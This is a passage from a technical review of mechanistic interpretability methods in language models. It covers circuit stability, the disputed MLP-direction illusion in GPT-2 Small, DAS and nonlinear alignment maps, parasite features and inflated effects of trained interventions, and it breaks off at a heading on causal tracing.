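| Singular or plural verb | 1.00 (8%) | 0.66 (80%) | 0.69 (75%) |
| Later year | not reported | 0.42 (21%) | 0.33 (21%) |

The average overlap is 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its overlap is above 0.8, and only one of these eight results is. But stability doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Llama circuits for verbs overlap more than most, yet they give a different answer from the model on at least three quarters of prompts.

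Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On the later-year task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that were wrong about equally often (20% and 19%). Of the 35 connections found by either version, the circuits shared 3, an overlap of 0.086. On the Mary and John task the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on most prompts, so there was little reason to expect them to match.

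The results are not completely arbitrary. When Méloux and colleagues varied everything at once on the later-year task in GPT-2 Small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits. The most common one appeared in 92% of the circuits, and about 50 appeared in roughly half or more. There may be a stable core of connections, with others that vary with the experimenter's choices.

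Some of the variation between prompts comes from the model itself. Even exact measurements of each connection's effect differed between prompts, typically with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Estimating the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP) added error, and the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Better estimates can reduce the error. Wu, Tonin and Cevher point out that EAP-IG gives every slope equal weight, even where the activation is not changing. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path between two prompts, where the slope is 5, then rises to 1 in the second half, where the slope is 1. Its contribution is 5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, but EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average slope and gets 3. Their method, CEAP, weights each slope by the change in the activation at that point. CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped at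 least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more.

### Do circuits work on new inputs?

A circuit that is stable on one set of prompts may still fail on others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested this with sentence templates, such as different ways to begin a sentence that needs a singular or plural verb. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups. The circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in a second small model.

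Intervening on a known circuit to control a model can backfire on a different sentence. In one case, researchers patched a circuit from one prompt to make the model favour plural verbs on another prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. This single case doesn't show how often that happens.

Training models to have mostly zero weights, which makes their circuits smaller, did not clearly help. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more. But on one of the two tasks tested, circuits for unrelated tasks came to overlap about as much, so the model may have been using the same few components for everything.

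Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues found a more encouraging average overlap of 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased datasets. Their result may differ because they averaged over many prompts, which can blend several circuits into one that looks stable but doesn't describe well how the model handles any single prompt.

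Different components can also carry out the same steps. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training, tasks and model sizes while the components changed. Two templates with separate circuits could therefore share an algorithm, and an overlap score would not reveal it. But a shared algorithm doesn't guarantee that particular heads will do the same job on new sentences, which researchers need if they want to edit or monitor those heads.

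## How can patching one direction create an effect the network does not produce?

Researchers who patch a whole attention head or MLP can learn that the component matters, but not which part of its activation carries the information. To find that part, they can patch a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can change the output as if the direction carried a particular piece of information, even when the component contributes almost nothing to the task.

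### How to patch along a direction

Let v be a direction, written as a vector of length 1. The value of an activation h along v is its projection, p = v · h. To patch from prompt A into prompt B, a researcher computes

patched activation = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

The result has A's value along v and B's value along every direction perpendicular to v.

This changes the output as intended only if two conditions hold. The two prompts must have different values along v, since otherwise p_A − p_B is close to zero. Moving the activation along v must also affect the output. A direction that really carries the information meets both conditions, but v can also meet them by mixing two unrelated directions:

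- A disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but no later part of the network reads it.
- A dormant direction hardly differs between the prompts, but would change the output if something moved it.

Patching along the disconnected direction or the dormant direction alone does nothing. But if v mixes the two, the difference along the disconnected direction makes p_A − p_B large, and the patch then moves the activation along all of v, including the dormant part.

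### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, multiplies it by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, and combines those with the weights (0, 2, 1):

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The network copies its input x to its output, apparently through the third unit. The first unit also holds x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second unit is dormant. It is 0 for every input, but raising it by 1 would raise the output by 2.

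Now patch from an input x′ into an input x along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The projections are x′/√2 and x/√2, so they differ by (x′ − x)/√2.
2. Multiplying this difference by v gives a change of (x′ − x)/2 in each of the first two units.
3. The patched hidden units are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x).
4. The output is 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

The network behaves exactly as if the patch had replaced its input. The table compares this patch with others for x = 1 and x′ = 5.

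| What the researcher patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

A researcher who looked only at outputs could not tell the last two patches apart. Replacing the first two units completely has no effect, but replacing a single direction within them has the full effect. The complete replacement leaves the second unit at 0, its value on every real input, while the patch along the direction pushes it to 2.

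The effect is strongest when v mixes the disconnected and dormant directions equally. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch changes the activation along the dormant direction by cos α × sin α times the difference between the two prompts' activations along the disconnected direction. The factor cos α × sin α is largest at 45°, where it equals one half.

### Null space and row space

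In a real MLP, researchers can work out which directions are disconnected. They make up the null space of its down-projection matrix, which consists of all the changes that the matrix sends to zero. The row space consists of all the directions perpendicular to the null space, and has at most 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. Any direction splits into one part from each:

v = v_null + v_row

Makelov and colleagues use this split as a test. They patch along v, then along v_row alone, rescaled to length 1. If v works by mixing a disconnected direction with a dormant one, v_row is the dormant part, and patching along it should have little effect. If patching along v_row still produces the effect, that is evidence against an illusion. They also check which of the two parts differs more between the prompts.

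### The experiment on GPT-2 Small

They applied the test to the position signal in the task with Mary and John. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-Inhibition heads, which send this signal, and the Name Mover heads, which read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction in this MLP that carries the signal. DAS adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it changes the output as the researcher intends. They patched between pairs of sentences that differ only in whether Mary or John comes first. If the patch replaces the position signal, the Name Mover heads should avoid the wrong position and the model should answer "John". They trained the direction on several hundred pairs and tested it on new names, objects and places in a sentence template not used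 in training.

Their main measure is the drop in logit difference:

drop = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (logit difference before it)

A drop of 0% means no change, and 100% means the model no longer prefers either name. They also report the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the patch makes the model prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Flip rate |
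|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The logit difference averages about 3.3 on these sentences. A drop of 46.7% would reduce it to about 1.8, which lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 27:1 to about 6:1. This is a large effect for one direction in one component, yet patching the whole MLP, which includes this direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right answer. Similarly, in the small network, patching a direction within two units produced the full effect even though patching both units entirely had none.

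Removing the null-space part of the direction cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, but even 13.5% overstates the row-space part's contribution to the original effect. That part has a length of about 0.75, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the patch 1/0.75² ≈ 1.8 times as strong. If the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change, the row-space part accounts for only about 7.6 of the original 46.7 points. The other five sixths comes from differences between the prompts that do not reach the rest of the network.

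Makelov and colleagues also looked at what the MLP adds to the residual stream. Without a patch, its output carried little information about the order of the names, at least along the direction that most affects the Name Mover heads' attention, but after the patch it clearly distinguished the two orders. The patch had therefore activated a pathway through the MLP that the model hardly uses on ordinary sentences.

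One could object that the MLP carries the signal in many dimensions, so a single direction misrepresents it. To check this, researchers trained a patch with 100 dimensions. It lowered the logit difference by 62%, but when they separated the null-space and row-space parts of all its directions and patched them independently, the drop was only 17%.

In another check, they gave an MLP random weights and trained a direction in it. Patching this direction changed the random MLP's output, and they added that change to the real MLP's output. The effect was even stronger than with the original direction. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so whether such a direction exists seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the network rather than on what it learned in training.

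### A direction that passes the test

The same training method found a much more convincing direction in the residual stream after layer 8. Its disconnected part is harder to define, because the later attention heads together read from every direction in the stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore approximated the row space as the 192-dimensional space, out of 768 dimensions, that the three Name Mover heads read to compute where to attend. The "null-space" part of the direction has a small effect of 13.9%, presumably through other heads, but the row-space part has an effect of 127.5%, compared with 140.7% for the full direction.

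Other evidence supports this. The learned direction has 91% of its length in the space that the Name Mover heads read, while a random direction would have half on average. The researchers also calculated the direction that most strongly shifts these heads' attention between the two names, without training on the model's answers. Patching along this direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, where 1 means identical and two random directions would typically score about 0.03.

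They then measured what each earlier component writes along the learned direction. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote different values for the two orders of the names. So we know which components write to the direction and which read from it, and both match the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by other methods.

The residual stream is also a safer place than the MLP to search for a direction to patch. Everything that earlier layers compute at the last token must pass through the residual stream, so no signal can bypass the patch. The position signal can bypass the MLP through the residual stream, so a patch inside the MLP can add a second, artificial signal that competes with the real one.

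### Why the effect may be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Suppose an early component writes a feature along a direction u, a later one reads it, and an MLP between them plays no part. The MLP will probably still contain both ingredients:

- It contains a dormant direction. The down-projection matrix can produce an output in any direction of the residual stream, so some pattern of neuron values produces u. The MLP does not normally write this feature, so that pattern should hardly vary with it.
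- It contains a disconnected direction that varies with the feature. The MLP's input contains the feature, and most of the dimensions of its neuron values lie in the null space, so the feature is likely to leave a trace there.

The second ingredient is less certain, because the nonlinear function that the MLP applies to each neuron could destroy the trace. To test this, Makelov and colleagues took activations from GPT-2 Small on ordinary text and added or subtracted a small amount of a random direction in the residual stream. They then trained a classifier to predict from the neuron values whether they had added or subtracted it. The classifier was right 87% of the time on average when the change was 1% of the activation's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was 10%. In the longer version of the paper, they also found that the geometry of activations survives fairly well in the null space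 alone, in every layer except the first.

This makes the argument plausible for GPT-2 Small, but the paper calls it informal and demonstrates the effect in only two settings, GPT-2 Small and fact recall in GPT-2 XL. In the second setting, the effect may help explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it. *Parasite Features (2026)* treats these illusions as a special case of a wider problem with trained interventions.

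### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, accept the algebra and agree that the effect will be common, but they consider it a fact about the geometry of activations, not an illusion. Activations vary in many directions across inputs, and nothing keeps this variation out of the null space of the next matrix. A direction that faithfully represents a variable can therefore have a large null-space part. They conclude that the test will reject good explanations along with bad ones.

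Their main example is the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null-space part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row-space part (0, 0.4, 0.2). For x = 1 and x′ = 5, the hidden activations differ by (4, 0, 4), so their projections onto the row-space part differ by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2) to the hidden units, which raises the output by 0.8 × (2 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.8. The patched network outputs 1.8 instead of 5, so the true direction seems to fail the test.

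The arithmetic is correct, but the row-space part has a length of about 0.45, and the patch formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling removes the gap, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the gap even larger. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and the activations differ by 4/√5 along it. The patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to the hidden units, and the output is 1 + 2 × 1.6 + 0.8 = 5.

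Rescaling has the same effect on the supposedly illusory direction:

| Direction | Full patch | Row-space part, not rescaled | Row-space part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixture, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions fail the test without rescaling, where the true one does worse, and both pass with it. The test cannot distinguish them because the network has only one output, so its row space is a single line. Every direction's row-space part lies on that line, and patching along it always replaces the whole output. The row space of GPT-2 Small's MLP can have 768 dimensions, so different directions can have different row-space parts and get different results. So the small network can't show whether the test works on a language model, and the 20% effect that Wu and colleagues calculated is no reason to distrust the test there.

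Their general point about the null space is still correct, but a direction with a large null-space part doesn't have to fail the rescaled test. Suppose two prompts differ only along v, by an amount d, and v_row has length r. The full patch adds d × v, but only d × v_row affects the later layers. Along the rescaled row-space part, v_row/r, the prompts differ by d × r, so that patch adds d × r × v_row/r = d × v_row, which has the same effect. A faithful direction can still fail if the prompts also differ in other ways that cancel the difference along v_row. Failing the test is therefore a strong reason to suspect an illusion, but it doesn't prove there is one.

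### How strong was the effect?

Wu and colleagues also doubt that there was much of an effect to explain. Patching the learned MLP direction made the wrong name score higher than the right one on only 4.2% of prompts, while GPT-2 Small gets about 91% of them right without patching. In their earlier work on another model, patches often succeeded about 85% of the time. When they repeated the GPT-2 experiment, patches succeeded about 4% of the time in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. By this measure DAS had worked properly, because a researcher would have concluded from the low success rate that the MLP carries almost no information about position.

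They add that the percentage drop in logit difference can make a trivial change look important. If a patch lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the model's behaviour is almost the same. The warning is fair, but it hardly applies to a model whose odds in favour of the right name fall from 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1 on a typical sentence.

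The flip rate can miss components that carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the position signal, so changing one of them may not reverse the answer. The experiments in Wu and colleagues' reply support this. When they trained a direction separately in each attention head of layer 8, the flip rate was 0% for every head, including the two S-Inhibition heads. Patching those two together gave a flip rate of less than 20%. A researcher who required a high flip rate would have rejected both the misleading MLP direction and the heads that produce the signal.

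Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may just make the model output one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design. The criticism doesn't apply to the task with Mary and John, where the test used new names and a new template.

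### What is still in dispute?

In the small network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. So we could say that the first two units contain two directions that both carry the input, and that their effects normally cancel. Wu and colleagues regard this as a legitimate second description of the same computation. On this view, patching along just one direction reveals hidden structure instead of creating a false effect.

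Makelov and colleagues concede that the two descriptions of the small network are equally good. If we rotate the axes of its hidden layer, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the unit that carries the signal, and the other two axes become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Which direction counts as illusory depends entirely on the choice of axes. Both patches also create hidden activations that no input produces, (3, 2, 1) for the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, 5) for the third unit, so we can't use that to tell which direction is illusory.

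For GPT-2 Small, the paper gives three reasons to reject the idea of two cancelling signals. First, the direction also appears in an MLP with random weights, which cannot have learned either signal. Second, strong signals that cancel almost exactly seem unlikely to be common, although researchers have found some attention heads that partly oppose each other. Third, if the paper's argument about MLPs is right, every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair, but most known circuits use only a few components.

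Makelov and colleagues also argue that the choice of axes is less arbitrary in a real network. In the small network, the first two units stand for the MLP and the third stands for the residual stream. An equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. Makelov and colleagues treat the two as separate parts because attention heads and MLPs seem to have different functions. This assumption is reasonable, but their case depends on it. Someone who counts any mixture of activations as a part of the model has much less reason to call the MLP direction illusory.

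The ICLR 2024 version of the paper does not cite or answer the reply, although Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, had joined as an author. It keeps the word "illusion", the test and the main results, but omits the longer version's discussion of why the word fits. It moves the small network to an appendix, where a caption acknowledges that anyone who patches arbitrary directions must treat the original and rotated networks as identical. It also adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset, which is similar to one of Wu and colleagues' criticisms.

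The two groups therefore agree on nearly all the measurements, and both locate the position signal in the residual stream around layer 8. They disagree about whether a direction counts as part of the model's mechanism if it affects the output only when a researcher patches it separately from the rest of its component. The −8% from patching the whole MLP is the most relevant figure for understanding what GPT-2 Small does on ordinary sentences. It is not evidence that this layer normally helps pass on the position signal, even though patching a trained direction inside the layer can change the answer.

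## Can a trained intervention find an algorithm the network does not run?

DAS found a direction in GPT-2 Small that changes the model's answers, although the MLP that contains it normally contributes almost nothing. Researchers also use DAS to test whether a network runs a particular algorithm. DAS trains an intervention until the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the intervention is flexible enough, this training can succeed even in a network that doesn't run the algorithm.

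### What it means to implement an algorithm

In the causal abstraction framework, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. The researcher writes the algorithm as a series of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Suppose a network is given two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm computes whether the items match in the first pair (L) and in the second (R), then answers "yes" if L and R are equal.

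To test this algorithm, the researcher chooses two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the value of L from the source into the base:

| Run of the algorithm | Items | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A B C | true | false | no |
| Source | D E F F | false | true | no |
| Base with the source's L | A A B C | false | false | yes |

The researcher then patches the part of the network's activation that supposedly holds L. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change from "no" to "yes". This test is demanding because the network also answers "no" for the source, so a patch that merely carried over that answer would fail. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that the network passes.

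### How DAS trains its subspace

DAS searches for the part of the activation that holds a variable:

1. Multiply the activation h by a matrix W that rotates it onto new axes, z = Wh.
2. Assign the first k coordinates of z to the variable.
3. Replace those k coordinates with their values from the source, and rotate the result back.
4. Let the network finish its computation from the patched activation.
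5. Adjust W to make the algorithm's answer more probable, without changing the network's weights.

If k is 1, this patches the activation along a single direction. The function that rearranges the activation, here W, is called the alignment map. After training, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on new pairs.

This training uses the algorithm's outputs as labels, so high accuracy shows that some patch makes the network behave like the algorithm. The strength of this evidence about the unpatched network depends on how many patches the search could choose from.

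### With enough freedom, any algorithm fits

A rotation can only find variables that lie in a flat subspace, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, including nonlinear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network, given five assumptions:

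- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

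The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and compute the value of the algorithm's variable. After the swap, the map can send the result to an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. In effect, the map runs the algorithm, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

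The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training could find one. They used a small three-layer network for the equality task. With linear maps, accuracy for L and R fell substantially in the third layer, as if these variables were present only in earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the map. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

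For one algorithm, however, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This algorithm copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. Further tests suggested that the nonlinear maps were still not powerful enough for it.

They then tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task with Mary and John. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learn this task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with all four. The maps reached 100% accuracy at every size even when the models had random weights. The largest model began to solve the task around step 3,000 of training, yet an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the first.

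Networks probably store some variables nonlinearly, and linear maps may miss them. But a map flexible enough to find any such variable can also find variables that the network doesn't compute. Researchers have no principled rule for how much flexibility to allow.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* describes matches that join two directions the model doesn't connect. One, the discriminative direction, separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't. The other, the steering direction, changes the output when the activation is moved along it. The misleading direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP had this structure too, but no later layer uses its discriminative part. In a parasite feature, the model may use both directions, but not together.

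One false rule of grammar makes verbs singular after masculine subjects and plural after feminine ones, so "The woman next to the counter" would continue with "are". A competent model doesn't follow this rule, but it may well represent both the subject's gender and the verb's number.

An invented example shows how a map could join them. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, gender (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and number (−1 for singular, 1 for plural), and the verb depends only on whether number is positive. "Man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). If we patch from "woman" into "man" along a direction at an angle α to the gender axis, number rises by 2 × cos α × sin α. This is at most 1, so number can reach 0 but never become positive.

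A rotation has this limit because it reads the difference between two activations along one direction and writes the change along that same direction. A general linear map can read along one direction, u, and write along another, c, as long as u · c = 1. Take u = (0.5, 0.25) and c = (1, 2). The reading is 0.25 for "woman" and −0.75 for "man". The difference is 1, so the patch adds (1, 2) to the activation for "man", which becomes (0, 1). This makes the verb plural, even though gender does not affect the verb in this model.

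*Parasite Features* proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the activations within each class vary little enough along the discriminative direction. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. The experiments used maps only slightly more expressive than rotations. The researchers rotated the whole activation, applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, and patched one of the two.

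With these maps, the subject's gender strongly controlled the number of the verb in Pythia-1B. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. The researchers then moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the output at each. Masculine and feminine subjects differed along one diagonal, but the verb changed from singular to plural along the other. When the researchers trained a map on real agreement between subject and verb, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce the matching verbs.

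This example is harmless because nobody would believe that gender determines verb number in English. The second task is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, carries a 1 and gets 91. If we replace that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, the answer should become 81. Earlier researchers could not find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations. The slightly more expressive maps found an apparent carry variable whose replacement changed the answer as predicted, with the strongest effect in layer 20.

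The model hardly needs the subspace that the map found. Ablating it lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% ± 0.13. The drop is larger than that variation, so the subspace may contribute slightly, and self-repair could hide a larger contribution. But the inputs and outputs showed the same perpendicular pattern as in the gender task. The researchers could even use the difference between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is unrelated to how carrying works.

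Llama could still have a real carry variable that it stores nonlinearly. Calling the discovered variable a parasite also depends on the two directions being causally independent in the model, and the paper acknowledges that causal independence is hard to define. Gender and verb number are independent in English grammar. For the carry, independence is inferred from the geometry and the ablation, so that conclusion is less certain.

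### How can part of an activation do more than the whole?

Directions trained with DAS often change the output more than whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation and involves no training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains this larger effect without assuming that DAS has isolated the variable from everything that interferes with it.

Let Δ be the source activation minus the base activation, and let w be the slope of the output measure, so that a small change c in the activation changes the output by about w · c. Whole-state patching adds Δ and changes the output by w · Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds only (d · Δ)d, so

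effect of d = (w · d)(d · Δ)

If we split the space into perpendicular directions and add up their effects, we get w · Δ again. This holds to first order, ignoring any curvature in how the output responds. One direction's effect can therefore exceed the total only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and whole-state patching has a positive effect, the largest effect of any single direction is

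largest effect / whole effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The best direction lies halfway between w and Δ. In the three-unit network that copies its input, Δ is proportional to (1, 0, 1) and w is (0, 2, 1), so cos θ is 1/√10 and the largest ratio is (1 + √10)/2, or about 2.08. The formula is exact here because the network is linear. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

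| What we patch | Change in output | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer | +4.0 | 5.0 |
| Best single direction | +8.3 | 9.3 |
| Everything perpendicular to that direction | −4.3 | −3.3 |

The best direction moves the dormant second unit from 0 to about 2.5, and the perpendicular part moves it back by the same amount. So the direction has a larger effect because it leaves out this correction, not because it represents the input more cleanly.

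### Changing the training objective

DAS normally minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable. This loss therefore rewards directions with larger effects, even effects larger than the network produces by itself. To test whether this causes the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They changed the objective but started from the same initial directions.

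They first patched the final layer's output at the last token. Every influence on the next token passes through this activation, so patching all of it has the same effect as replacing the whole input. When they trained a direction with cross-entropy, patching along it had a larger effect than this full effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the full effect. When they instead trained the direction to minimize the squared distance from the full effect, the median result was within 3.0% of it.

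The geometry also predicted how large the excess could be. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between w and Δ was 79.7°, and at that angle the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the whole effect. They measured the angle in each case before training, and it predicted the largest effect they could find, with a typical error of 2.1–5.6% depending on the model.

The researchers also considered whether whole-state patching understated the effect of the variable of interest. This may happen when a source sentence differs from the base in two ways with opposite effects, because whole-state patching copies both. The trained directions still exceeded the effect of whole-state patching in all 84 cases when the researchers changed only whether the subject was singular or plural.

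Most researchers patch earlier layers, where one position usually carries only part of the information. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, but most of these changes were small. Much of the excess arose because the trained patch could make later heads attend more to the patched position. Keeping attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

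The target of the objective mattered more than the type of loss. Squared error still produced an excess in these layers when the target was the effect of replacing the whole input, but most of the excess disappeared when the target was the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. This shows that the objective largely determines the size of a trained effect. The new direction could still be the wrong one, since a wrong direction can also have an effect of the right size.

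### Does a larger effect mean a better method?

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, ranks methods of finding directions by how strongly the resulting patches change a model's output on 29 linguistic tasks. DAS came first, with a median score 2.1–3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, which affects 19 of the tasks. Correcting this raised the scores of several competing methods nearly to that of whole-state patching, but DAS still scored higher than all of them.

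They then rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and looked at the sites where DAS did best. At those sites, almost all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching consisted of effects beyond what the network itself produces. So the benchmark correctly measured which method changes the output most, but this doesn't establish which method best locates the variable.

For any trained direction, they recommend a check in three steps:

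1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence. Use whichever gives the site the larger effect.
2. Divide the trained effect by this figure. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the trained direction does, don't treat the trained effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

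They also suggest repeating the patch with attention fixed, to see how much of the effect depends on it.

The third step would have caught the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP, because patching the whole MLP did not lower the logit difference. The second step is less decisive, because a direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation and still carry the right signal. The well-supported direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream. The check can also miss a contribution that depends on three or more parts of the sentence together.

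### Activations the network never produces

Researchers can also judge an intervention by comparing the patched activations with those that real inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even simple patches can produce activations outside the normal range. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. With enough patches, some activations will fall outside the natural region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

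They found such shifts in practice with DAS, with patches along the difference between two averages, and with activations reconstructed by sparse autoencoders. In each case, patched activations differed more from natural activations than natural activations did from each other.

A shift can be harmless, for example if it lies in the null space of the next layer. Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, as the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP did, or if it changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. Whether a shift is harmful depends on the claim being tested, because a shift that doesn't affect the final output may still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

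As a partial remedy, they added a term to the training objective that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the gap between the two without lowering interchange accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a variant also made interventions work better on unfamiliar inputs. They present this as a first step. It wouldn't rule out every parasite feature, because a patch that makes gender control the verb could produce an activation that the model also reaches with ordinary plural subjects.

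### What keeps the method informative?

One defense of DAS is that the most extreme results come from maps that few researchers use. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with a linear map roughly followed the model's own ability during training, while the eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. Rotations also failed to find the carry variable. Restricting the map therefore removes many false matches, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but say they can't formally justify this. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

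Testing on new inputs also helps catch false findings, if the inputs are different enough from the training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the task with Mary and John. It had reached 100% accuracy on random networks when the test used new sentence pairs but the names could overlap with those in training. A map that works only for names it has seen probably relies on memorization.

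Testing on new inputs is less effective at detecting an inflated effect, because the effect can be the same for every name. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the whole effect in all 13 cases when tested on new sentence templates with two names. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction, but often no single direction could exceed the whole effect on those sentences.

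Comparison tasks can show how much the training achieves by itself. CausalGym also scored each method by its selectivity, the measure Hewitt and Liang used for probes. By this measure, DAS did better than whole-state patching on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models. Researchers can make a more specific comparison by testing a similar but false algorithm. If they can make gender control the verb as easily as they can make number control it, success with number is weak evidence that the model follows the rule.

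## Why does locating a fact not show where to edit it?

Patching changes a model's activations during a single run, while editing its weights changes its behaviour permanently. In experiments, the location that patching identified was almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. Many researchers have nevertheless used patching to decide which weights to edit, because it seems natural to edit a fact where the model stores it.

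### Causal tracing

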